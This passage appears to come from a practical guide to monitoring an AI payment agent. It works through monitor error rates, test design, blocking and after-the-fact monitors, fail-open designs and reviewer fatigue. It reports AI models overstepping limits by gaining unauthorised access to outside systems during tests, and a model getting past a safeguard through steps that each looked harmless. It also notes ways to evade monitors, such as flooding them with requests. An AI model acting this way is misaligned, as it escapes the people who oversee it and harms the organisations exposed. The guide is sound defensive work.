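precision = *b*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Changing one rate at a time shows which improvement matters more:

| Monitor | Precision with 10 harmful calls a day | Precision with 1 harmful call a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% false positives, 17% misses | 17% | 2% |
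| 0.4% false positives, no misses | 20% | 2% |
| 0.1% false positives, 17% misses | 45% | 8% |

Cutting the false positive rate to a quarter of its value more than doubles precision, the share of alarms that are true, while eliminating every miss barely changes it. If one call a day is harmful, the monitor can flag only about one in 12,000 harmless calls for half its alarms to be true.

The company can also raise precision by checking only the types of call that are more often harmful. If the one harmful call is always a payment, a monitor that checks only the 1,000 payments will raise about 4 false alarms a day, and precision returns to 17%.

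A false positive rate per call also understates the disruption to suppliers. Each invoice takes ten calls, so if false alarms occur independently at a rate of 0.4% per call, about 4% of honest invoices (1 − 0.996¹⁰) will trigger at least one.

An alarm can be useful even when precision is low. An alarm from this monitor multiplies the odds of harm by 0.83 ÷ 0.004, or about 208. When one call a day is harmful, the odds rise from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 48. That is enough reason to check the payment, but not to accuse anyone of fraud. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. A quick second check, such as looking for a clerk's record of verifying the account, could clear many of the false alarms about payments.

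### How much a small test can show

The classifier missed 9 of 52 cases, a miss rate of 17%. The 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests, runs from roughly 9% to 30%. A company that faces 50 attempted frauds a year would miss about 5 at the low end of that range and about 15 at the high end.

Larger tests narrow the interval slowly. Ten times as many cases with the same miss rate (90 misses in 520) would give an interval of about 14% to 21%, roughly a third as wide. The false positive rate is easier to estimate precisely because harmless calls are plentiful. If a monitor flags 40 of 10,000 harmless calls, the interval is about 0.29% to 0.54%, or 29 to 54 false alarms a day.

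A monitor that catches every fraud in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* test frauds is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *m* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so a monitor that catches all 50 frauds in a test could still have a miss rate of about 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the monitor would have to catch about 300 frauds in a row.

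These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Fifty copies of the Harlow email with different suppliers' names test the same trick fifty times, so a monitor will probably catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

They also assume that the test cases resemble the harm the company will face, and the choice of cases can matter as much as their number. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate rose from under 1% to 23% when they selected the test attacks differently. More cases of the original kind would only have made the low figure more precise. A company that reads "misses under 1% of attacks" in a supplier's brochure should therefore ask who chose the attacks and how hard they tried to get past the monitor.

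### What each kind of test case can establish

A company can test its monitor on real incidents, synthetic cases it plants, and ordinary traffic, none of which can replace the others.

| Test material | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | Whether the monitor catches harm that has already happened | How often it misses harm that nobody noticed, or harm of a new kind |
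| Planted synthetic cases | The miss rate on those cases, and whether an alarm reaches a person who acts on it | The miss rate on real harm, unless the cases resemble it |
| Ordinary traffic | The number of alarms a day and, once people have investigated them, the false positive rate | The miss rate |

Real incidents are the most convincing test material, but there are usually few of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed the fourth because it had left out some transcripts of runs with internet access, so this miss can't be used to measure how well a monitor would have judged those transcripts.

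Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also designed this search after it knew what the four incidents looked like, and all four came from tests built by the same outside partner. The search is therefore stronger evidence against many similar incidents than against incidents of a different kind.

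Running the monitor on ordinary traffic shows how much work it will create, but is of little use for estimating how many harmful calls it misses, because finding those means reading calls that raised no alarm. In the example with 10 harmful calls a day, the monitor leaves about 9,950 calls unflagged, of which 1.7 on average are harmful. A reviewer who read unflagged calls at random would have to read nearly 6,000 for each harmful one they found.

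Even measuring the false positive rate takes some care. If the company assumed that its traffic contained no harmful calls, it would count all 48 of the day's alarms as false, calculate a rate of 0.48% instead of 0.4%, and overlook eight harmful calls.

The company can test the monitor with planted cases, for which it knows the right answer in advance. It can take the trace of a real invoice, insert a change of bank account before the payment, and check whether the monitor flags the change. This doesn't require the agent to misbehave. Sending the agent a fake supplier email is more realistic, but if the agent refuses to follow it, the company learns nothing about the monitor. Planted cases cover only the frauds their author can imagine, so old frauds, including those at other companies, make good models for them.

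### What the AI companies publish about their own monitors

Large AI developers have the same problem with the agents they use internally. GovAI studied what developers disclose about after-the-fact monitoring of these agents, and knew of only two, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, but Anthropic's published figure covers only cases the monitor flagged, and OpenAI's covers only cases that employees had noticed themselves.

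Neither figure measures how well the whole process works. A flagged transcript still has to pass later filters and reach a reviewer, who must then decide to act on it. In a hypothetical example, a monitor covers 90% of agent activity and flags 90% of the attacks in it. If the filters keep 70% of those and reviewers escalate 80% of the attacks they see, the process catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45% of attacks. A company that published only the 90% flagging rate would appear to catch twice as many.

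GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what fraction of their models' output they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report what fraction of synthetic attacks the monitoring process sends to human review;
3. report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate;
4. report how long it takes to detect an attack;
5. make their synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they fear, since otherwise the second and third figures are not informative.

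The fifth is the hardest to meet, because nobody has many real attacks to compare with. The first should be much easier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has expanded offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents. This is progress in coverage, but "most" is not the fraction GovAI asked for.

Outside reviewers can see some information that is not public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that misaligned models, which have aims their developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. It also describes how Anthropic monitors its internal agents and tests those monitors. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but attributed this more to the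 models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples withheld from the public version of the report also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports GovAI's complaint, because a careful outsider who read everything published would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

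Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The reviewers had started under the earlier terms and did not have that access, so METR's later assessments should rest on better evidence.

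Another way to test a monitor is to try deliberately to defeat it. METR's *Updates* list two such exercises in 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and later a METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, so the developers' own tests had left gaps, though a count of vulnerabilities does not give a monitor's miss rate.

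The November proposal *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) goes further by calling for independent evaluators to work inside the developer and test six claims about its monitors. These include that the monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect an agent running outside the developer's control, and that they are themselves trusted.

### A procedure for the payment monitor

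The company can start with a silent trial, in which the monitor scores every call but holds none. Over 20 working days, it would score 200,000 calls. The monitor should save every score, not just the alarms, so that the company can later work out which calls would have triggered an alarm at any given threshold. Existing controls must stay in place during the trial, and a clerk who finds a real fraud among the silent alarms should act on it.

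The trial also gives a first estimate of the base rate. If clerks confirm 16 harmful calls among the alarms and the monitor misses 17% of harmful calls, the true number was probably about 16 ÷ 0.83, or 19, which is roughly one a day. If the miss rate is between 9% and 30%, the estimate ranges from 18 to 23. The estimate leaves out any kind of fraud that the monitor never detects.

The next step is to set the threshold by the cost of each error. Suppose a missed harmful call costs $8,000, about the size of a Harlow invoice, and a false alarm costs $10 in staff time and delay. The three thresholds from the start of the section would then have these average daily costs:

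| Alarm at a score of | 10 harmful calls a day | 1 harmful call a day | 1 harmful call in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | $6,000 | $2,400 | $2,004 |
| 7 or more | $14,000 | $1,760 | $414 |
| 9 or more | $36,050 | $3,650 | $86 |

The cheapest threshold is different in each column, so copying another company's setting makes little sense, even if the monitor is identical. When one call a day is harmful, the cheapest of the three thresholds has a precision of only 2%, but the monitor is still worth having because it prevents about $6,640 of losses at a cost of $400 in false alarms.

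An alarm is worth raising when the chance of harm, *p*, satisfies *p* × $8,000 > (1 − *p*) × $10, or when *p* is above about 1 in 800. This assumes that clerks investigate the 800th alarm as carefully as the first. If they don't, the threshold has to be higher than 1 in 800. For an agent that drafts internal memos, a mistake might cost $20 instead of $8,000, and an alarm would be worth raising only when the chance of harm was above 1 in 3.

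Once the monitor is live, the company should keep planting cases in its traffic. Five a week would make 260 a year, and 44 misses would give an interval of about 13% to 22% for the miss rate, much narrower than 52 cases allow. The gateway has to recognise planted payments and stop them from reaching the bank, whatever the monitor and the clerks decide. The clerks should not know which alarms are planted. The company can record whether the monitor raised an alarm, whether the alarm reached a clerk, what the clerk did and how long it took. These records would cover most of what GovAI asks AI developers to report.

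Planted cases are no longer a fair test of the monitor once the company has used them to adjust it, so the company should keep some only for testing. It should also add new types of fraud as criminals invent them. When it estimates how common real fraud is, it has to leave out the planted cases.

The company needs to retest the monitor whenever the model behind either the agent or the monitor changes. A new monitor may use the scale differently. In Apollo Research's coding example, different models rated the same violation anywhere from 2 to 7. A threshold of 7 that worked for the old monitor might therefore let through most of what it used to stop. The company can run the new monitor alongside the old one for a few days, without letting it raise alarms, and use its scores to choose a new threshold.

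To compare miss rates, the company should run both versions on the same planted cases and look at the ones on which they disagree. Suppose the old monitor missed 9 of 52 cases and the new one misses 5. The new one caught five that the old one missed, and missed one that the old one caught. If the two were equally good, six disagreements would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time, so the company would need more cases before it relaxed any other control because of the upgrade.

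## Deciding which actions must wait for a check

A monitor with a well-chosen threshold can still raise its alarm too late to save Harlow Paper's $7,900. But making every action wait for a check would slow down all 10,000 of the agent's daily calls, most of which can do no harm by themselves. The company therefore has to choose which calls must wait and which a monitor can review later.

### Harm that comes before the alarm

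The choice depends on how soon harm follows the action, how fast the harm grows, and whether anyone can undo it. An action should wait if it could do serious, lasting harm before a later review led someone to step in. The faster the review, the fewer actions need to wait. For the payment agent, the test gives these results:

| Action | When harm follows | How the harm grows | Can the company undo it? | When to check |
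|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice or look up a vendor | Only through a later action | It doesn't | There is nothing to undo | Afterwards |
| Change a vendor's bank account | At the next payment, nine seconds later in the Harlow case | With every invoice from that vendor | Yes, until a payment goes out | Before the next payment to that vendor |
| Pay an invoice | At once | With every further payment | Often not | Before the payment |
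| Email a supplier | At once | As people copy and forward it | No | Before sending, if the email could contain anything confidential |
| Log an invoice as paid | When someone relies on the entry | Slowly | Yes, with a correction | Afterwards |

The agent can carry on while the monitor examines a change of bank account, as long as the payment waits for the result.

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, which introduces a blocking monitor for coding agents, applies a similar test and reserves blocking for harm that is immediate and hard to reverse. Leaking private data to the public internet qualifies, because nobody can reliably recall the copies. A security flaw in new code usually doesn't, because it is harmless until developers merge the code into their product, and a review can catch it before then. However, changes that weaken protections already in use, such as a live firewall,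 do qualify. A verdict on whether an agent has overstated its research results can wait seconds or minutes, which leaves time for a more capable model to judge the work.

In accounts payable, emailing one supplier's prices to a competitor would be a leak. A faulty script for reconciling the accounts would be more like the code flaw, as long as someone reviews it before it runs on the real accounts.

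### What staged checks cost in time

Builders of blocking monitors often limit the delay by checking in stages, as Anthropic does with the two passes of auto mode. In Apollo's version, rules settle the easy calls, a quick model examines the rest, and a strong model examines only what the quick one escalates. The average delay per call is then:

average delay = rule time + (share sent to quick model × its delay) + (share sent to strong model × its delay)

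In Apollo's own traffic, rules settle 55% of calls, which leaves 45% for the quick model. The strong model receives 6% of all calls. Apollo gives the added delay only as a percentage, so assume that the quick model takes 1 second, the strong model takes 6, and the rules take practically no time:

0 + (0.45 × 1) + (0.06 × 6) = 0.81 seconds

An invoice with ten calls would take 8.1 seconds longer. The alternatives compare as follows:

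| Arrangement | Added delay per invoice | Strong-model checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model checks every call | 60 seconds | 10,000 |
| Staged checks, with Apollo's shares | 8.1 seconds | 600 |
| Strong model checks payments only | 6 seconds | 1,000 |

Checking only payments is the quickest of the three options, and it could stop the Harlow fraud if the monitor's input also shows where the account number came from. But the agent's emails would go out unchecked. Staged checks cover every call, but if the quick model passes a harmful action, the strong model never checks it.

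Apollo's shares come from coding, which is less repetitive than a payment agent's work. If rules could clear everything except payments, and the quick model escalated one payment in ten to the strong model, the quick model would receive 10% of calls and the strong model 1%. The average delay would fall to 0.16 seconds per call, or 1.6 seconds per invoice.

### Slow answers and parallel checks

Hardly any call has the average delay. With Apollo's shares and the assumed delays, 55% of calls have no noticeable delay, 39% are delayed by 1 second, and 6% are delayed by 7 seconds because they go through both models. If escalations were independent, 46% of invoices with ten calls (1 − 0.94¹⁰) would include at least one 7-second delay.

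Averages also hide the occasional very slow check. Suppose that one in 100 of the strong model's checks takes a minute instead of 6 seconds. The average delay per call rises only from 0.81 to 0.84 seconds, but about six calls a day wait for a minute or more. A company comparing monitors should therefore ask for the delay that 99% of checks stay under. It should also set a time limit, perhaps 20 seconds, after which the agent leaves the payment on hold and starts the next invoice.

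Some checks can run while the agent works. In the Harlow case, the agent changed the account at 10:31:55 and asked to pay at 10:32:04. A seven-second check that began with the change would have finished at 10:32:02, while the agent was matching the purchase order, so it would have added no delay. The company can let the agent keep working during the check only because it can restore the old account if the check fails.

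The agent can also work on other invoices while one waits for its check. Each payment still goes out a few seconds later than it would without the check, but the agent gets through almost as many invoices in a day.

Starting the quick and strong models at the same time helps less. It would cut the longest normal wait from 7 seconds to 6, but the strong model would have to check 4,500 calls a day instead of 600.

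### Watcher Live

Watcher Live works with Claude Code and Codex, and customers can connect other agents to it. Its rules approve actions that only read data, and customers can add rules of their own. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna is the quick model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 is the strong one. Both rate an action's severity from 1 to 10, with a threshold of 6, and customers can choose another:

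| Severity | Meaning | Example | When Apollo recommends blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Harmless, or easy to correct | Running tests | Never |
| 4–6 | The agent oversteps, but people can mostly repair the result | Opening a password file without needing to | Under strict settings |
| 7–8 | Serious loss of control | Overwriting the history of shared code | Even under permissive settings |
| 9–10 | Irreversible or catastrophic harm | Sending money | Always |

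Apollo defines severity as the loss of control that an action causes or reveals. An action that does little damage can therefore score 8 if it suggests that the agent is deceptive or hijacked. The monitor also rates the harm likely to follow. If a hijacked agent is about to open a password file, nothing has leaked yet, but letting it continue has no benefit. By the same reasoning, the monitor could block the change to Harlow's account without waiting for the payment.

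Sending money scores 9 only if the user has not clearly and specifically authorised it. An ordinary payment to Harlow's usual account should score much lower, provided the accounts system sends the monitor confirmation that the account is on file.

Apollo measured accuracy on 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions, which it created by planting failures of a chosen severity in real coding work. It measured cost and delay on 7,500 calls from its own recent coding sessions. Apollo also sells a cheaper version, Lite, which escalates fewer calls and uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the strong model.

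| Result | Default | Lite |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions caught (8–10) | 92.9% | 88.4% |
| Benign actions blocked (1–3) | None | Under 1% |
| Added cost | 3–5% | 1–3% |
| Added delay | 6–8% | 8–12% |

The default version caught every case rated 9 or 10, so its high-severity misses were all rated 8. Lite costs less but adds more delay. Apollo does not explain why, though a cheaper model can take longer to answer. A company that needs quick decisions should measure the delay rather than infer it from the price.

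These results are promising, but Apollo sells the product, and the harmful cases were synthetic. Apollo also chose the models and thresholds that did best on its own evaluations, so the figures may somewhat overstate Watcher's performance. The main results leave out actions rated 4 to 7, which are the closest to the threshold and probably the hardest to judge. In daily use, Watcher blocks fewer than one action in 1,000. At that rate, it would block fewer than ten of the payment agent's actions a day, but the rate doesn't show how many of those blocks would be correct.

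The percentages for delay may not apply to other work either. An average delay of 0.81 seconds per call would be 6–8% only if each call took 10 to 14 seconds without the monitor, which is plausible for a coding agent that runs long tests. The five calls listed for invoice 4471 took 14 seconds in total, so adding 0.81 seconds to each would slow them by about 29%.

The monitor's speed also depends on what it reads. Apollo found that leaving out tool results, which make up most of the text, made the monitor much cheaper and faster but slightly less accurate. Removing the agent's messages made it worse. Anthropic, by contrast, withholds the agent's prose from the classifier in Claude Code. The two companies tested on different cases, so anyone building a payment monitor should test it both with and without the agent's messages.

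### Letting rules choose what a model checks

Watcher still sends nearly half of all calls to a language model. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tests a system in which rules alone decide which actions a model examines. A rule can match a single action or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. For the payment agent, a sequence rule might select any change of bank account that follows an email about bank details.

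Before each selected action runs, the model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, examines it together with the earlier trace and classifies it as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run, and the system is then meant to block the action and shut the agent down.

A language model also improved the rules and the auditor's instructions by studying earlier mistakes. The researchers accepted a revision only if it raised this score:

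*J* = true positive rate − false positive rate − 0.1 × (tokens used ÷ tokens used at the start)

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and providers charge for them. Over five rounds on 80 runs, *J* rose from 0.325 to 0.829. The final value was 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.1 × (15,700 ÷ 34,300).

The researchers then replayed 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks that had played no part in the tuning. Of these, 81 were harmful.

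| What the model checks | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by the improved rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The improved rules saved 69% of the tokens and caught 59 harmful runs instead of 66. Ten runs raised an alarm only when the model checked every action, and in five of them the rules had skipped the decisive one. Two of the skipped actions were mouse clicks, which the record identified only by a number, so the rules could not take into account what the agent had clicked.

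The study did not measure delay. If each check took 6 seconds, the wait per run would fall from about 49 seconds to 14.

The detection rates depend partly on the researchers' decision to count refusals as alarms. The model's provider refused to process some of the traces, apparently because of their harmful content. Of the 59 detections, 14 were based only on a refusal. Without refusals, the improved rules would have caught at least 55.6% of harmful runs, and having the model check everything would have caught at least 64.2%. These are minimums because checking stopped after a refusal.

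The false positive rate was also unstable, rising from 5.9% to 24.2% on a separate set of 33 harmless runs. At these rates, if the agent handled 1,000 honest invoices a day, the system would shut it down between 59 and 242 times. Zhang and colleagues show that rules can save a lot of money, but their system raises too many false alarms to control payments.

### Reviewing work while it continues or after it ends

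After-the-fact review can use slower, more powerful models because no action has to wait for it. OpenAI has monitored its internal coding agents this way. At one stage, it used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read 99.9% of their traffic and sent serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that also covers models that use tools during training and testing. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response.

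OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If these teams cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors.

Once somebody decides to stop a research job, OpenAI's *Control Room* can halt the model's output within 35 seconds by refusing the job's next request to the model. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the delay comes from a cache, a temporary store used when the system checks permissions, and OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop.

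A payment agent could do a lot of damage within those limits. If it works an eight-hour day, it makes a payment every 29 seconds. During a 30-minute wait for the alert and another 30 minutes for the decision, it would make 125 more payments. If all were misdirected and averaged $8,000, the company would lose $1 million. The final 35 seconds would add only about one payment, so faster detection would help much more than a faster stop.

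Monitors can also pause an agent partway through its work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got past a safeguard by taking steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole run as it happens. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

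Pausing works well for harm that builds up gradually. If the agent overpaid every supplier by $50, no single payment would justify a block. But if a monitor detected the pattern after ten invoices, pausing would limit the loss to $500, instead of the $50,000 it would reach by a midnight review.

### Checks before a stock-market order

US stockbrokers already have to check orders before sending them to an exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), and it applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers direct access to one. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, explains in its *Market Access* guidance that firms must control the risks to themselves, to other market participants and to the stability of the financial system.

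The controls reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders whose price or size is outside set limits, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The rule sets no maximum delay, but trading firms compete on speed, so they have good reason to keep the checks short. Comparing a few numbers with fixed limits can take microseconds, similar to the 7 microseconds that the monitor took in Gurram's tests.

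The Harlow payment would have passed all of these checks, because the amount was normal and the invoice was not a duplicate. Numerical limits can't establish whether an account belongs to Harlow Paper. We therefore can't infer much from the speed of trading controls about how quickly a monitor can judge what a user authorised.

The company could still limit the payment agent's total payments, which would restrict how fast losses could grow even if the monitor missed individual frauds. Suppose it allows at most $20,000 a day to accounts changed in the past month. One fraudulent payment of $7,900 would get through, but if a criminal redirected ten suppliers' payments of that size at once, only two would go through that day. Brokers also have to test their controls regularly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* notes that these tests support a yearly certification by the firm's chief executive. A company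 could require the same certification from whoever is responsible for its payment agent.

### When the monitor stops working

A blocking monitor can crash, lose its connection or exceed its time limit, so the company has to decide in advance what the agent may do when that happens. A system that fails closed stops the agent, while one that fails open lets it continue unchecked. Control Room fails closed, so if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, research models cannot produce output until it is working again.

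For payments, the cost of failing open or closed is easy to estimate. A two-hour monitor outage in an eight-hour day affects about 250 payments. If one payment a day is fraudulent, the company can expect 0.25 frauds during the outage. A monitor with a 17% miss rate would have stopped about 0.21 of them. If each fraud costs $8,000, letting every payment through therefore costs about $1,660 on average. Failing closed, which means holding payments until the monitor returns, is cheaper if the delay costs less than $6.64 per payment. A two-hour delay will rarely cost a company that much.

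That calculation assumes fraud is no more common during an outage. But if the system fails open, a criminal or a misbehaving agent has a reason to cause an outage, for example by flooding the monitor with requests. This makes the case for failing closed much stronger than it would be based on the $1,660 alone.

While the monitor is down, the agent can keep reading invoices and matching orders, and the monitor can review those calls once it recovers. During a long outage, a short program could release payments that match a purchase order and go to an account a clerk has verified, up to a fixed daily total. Payments to new or changed accounts would wait until the monitor or a person had checked them.

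A refusal by the monitor's provider is also a small outage. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the provider refused 15 of the 347 requests under the improved rules. It refused one because the task said to take screenshots "silently", and accepted the same request without that word. Failing closed worked well in those tests because 14 of the refusals occurred in harmful runs. But the provider also refused a request in one of the 68 harmless runs, and at that rate failing closed would hold about 15 of the payment agent's legitimate invoices each day.

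The company should test the fallback by switching off the monitor in a copy of the payment system and asking the agent to pay an invoice. If the payment goes through, the system may be reusing an old approval, or the agent may have a route to the bank that bypasses the monitor.

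## Human approval, review and response

When a monitor holds a payment, someone has to decide what happens to it. People can also step in earlier, by approving the agent's plan or its individual actions, or later, by stopping the agent. They catch different mistakes at each of these stages, and the same few clerks do all of this work.

### Four jobs and what they cost

| Job | Assumed workload | Hours a day | Effect on the Harlow fraud |
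|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each payment | 1,000 payments at 30 seconds | 8.3 | Stops it only if the clerk learns that the account has just changed |
| Approve a plan for every 50 invoices | 20 plans at 5 minutes | 1.7 | Stops it if a monitor holds any departure from the plan |
| Review alarms | 48 alarms at 5 minutes | 4 | Stops it if the monitor flags the payment and the clerk agrees |
| Stop the agent | Rare, but someone must be available | Close to 0 | Too late for this payment, but prevents later ones |

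The 48 alarms come from a monitor that checks all 10,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful, and has the same error rates as Anthropic's classifier. Approving all 10,000 calls by hand would take 83 hours a day.

In thirty seconds, a clerk can read the supplier's name and the amount, both of which were correct in the Harlow run. In five minutes, a clerk can open the trace, find the change of account at 10:31:55 and look for a record of a phone call. Reviewing only the flagged payments takes about half as long in total as reviewing every payment and gives the clerk ten times as long for each one, but no clerk sees the payments that the monitor fails to flag.

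The company also needs more staff time than the alarms take up on average. If alarms arrive at random over an eight-hour day and each takes five minutes to handle, a clerk with 48 of them is busy half the time, and an alarm waits 2.5 minutes on average before the clerk starts on it. With 80 alarms the average wait is 12.5 minutes, and with 96 the clerk can no longer keep up.

Some companies combine these jobs. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who built a filter for coding agents. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. If the payment company sent a tenth of its payments to a clerk, the approvals would take 50 minutes a day. Vorwerck also describes an engineer at another company who still checks every call by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure, and one at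 a third who does not let the classifier approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, so they show that such arrangements can work but are weak evidence of how common they are.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, Anthropic compared its classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

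The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. A clerk who spent 30 seconds approving each payment would reach the 50th prompt in 25 minutes.

The published figures also show how far the two overlapped:

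| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. A person who clicks through every prompt therefore adds very little, even as a second check on an imperfect monitor. The study did not test people who investigate a few flagged actions at length.

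The testers had no systems of their own at stake, and an engineer guarding a live database might read more carefully. But the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation. Anthropic also makes the product that came out ahead, though it still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Sending money carries similar stakes, so a clerk should check the riskiest payments, but the study gives good reason not to ask for approval of all 1,000.

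Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

### Why approval becomes a habit

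Claude Code's users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most prompts concern safe commands, and people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so these figures do not prove that users approve prompts carelessly. But a plan gives users something substantial to judge. "Pay these 50 invoices to the accounts on file and leave vendor records alone" takes a few minutes to consider, and the monitor could then flag the change to Harlow's account as a departure from that plan.

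*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. A company should therefore not take a clerk's 500 approvals in a row as evidence that it can safely stop requiring approval.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who did not. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot show cause, but it gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will make people more careful. Many of the developers also found supervision mentally demanding, even though most said that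 agents had reduced their workload.

Some prompts leave out what a person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. (Some reports involved both.)

The prompt "Pay $7,900 to Harlow Paper?" has the same fault. A better one would be "Pay $7,900 to account 9915? The agent entered this account nine seconds ago. No clerk has verified it, and the bank may be unable to return the money." *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the action is reversible. It also cautions that more transparency does not always make oversight easier. Attaching the full trace to every prompt would add text that the clerk may skip.

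### Too many alarms

Reviewing alarms avoids most of the routine prompts, but it can also tire reviewers because most alarms are false. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, cited an estimate that 85% to 99% of alarm signals from medical devices needed no clinical intervention. It warned that staff become desensitised and may turn alarms down or off.

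A similar share of the payment monitor's alarms would be false, at 83% if 10 calls a day are harmful and 98% if only one is. However, a hospital patient can set off several hundred alarms a day, while a clerk would face 48. The hospital evidence shows that trained people can stop responding to alarms even when lives are at stake, but the company cannot use it to work out how many alarms a clerk can handle.

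Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect for people who review the actions of coding agents. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a harmful action falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. If the limit is 25 reviews, the reliability on alarm number *n* is:

1 − 0.02 × (*n* − 25), for *n* above 25, and never less than 0.2

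On the 48th alarm of the day, the reviewer would have a 54% chance of recognising a harmful call. Applying this formula to the three thresholds from the payment monitor's tests, with 10 harmful calls spread evenly through the day and one clerk, gives:

| Alarm at a score of | Alarms a day | Harmful calls flagged | Harmful calls the clerk stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | about 210 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
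| 7 or more | about 48 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| 9 or more | 10 or 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

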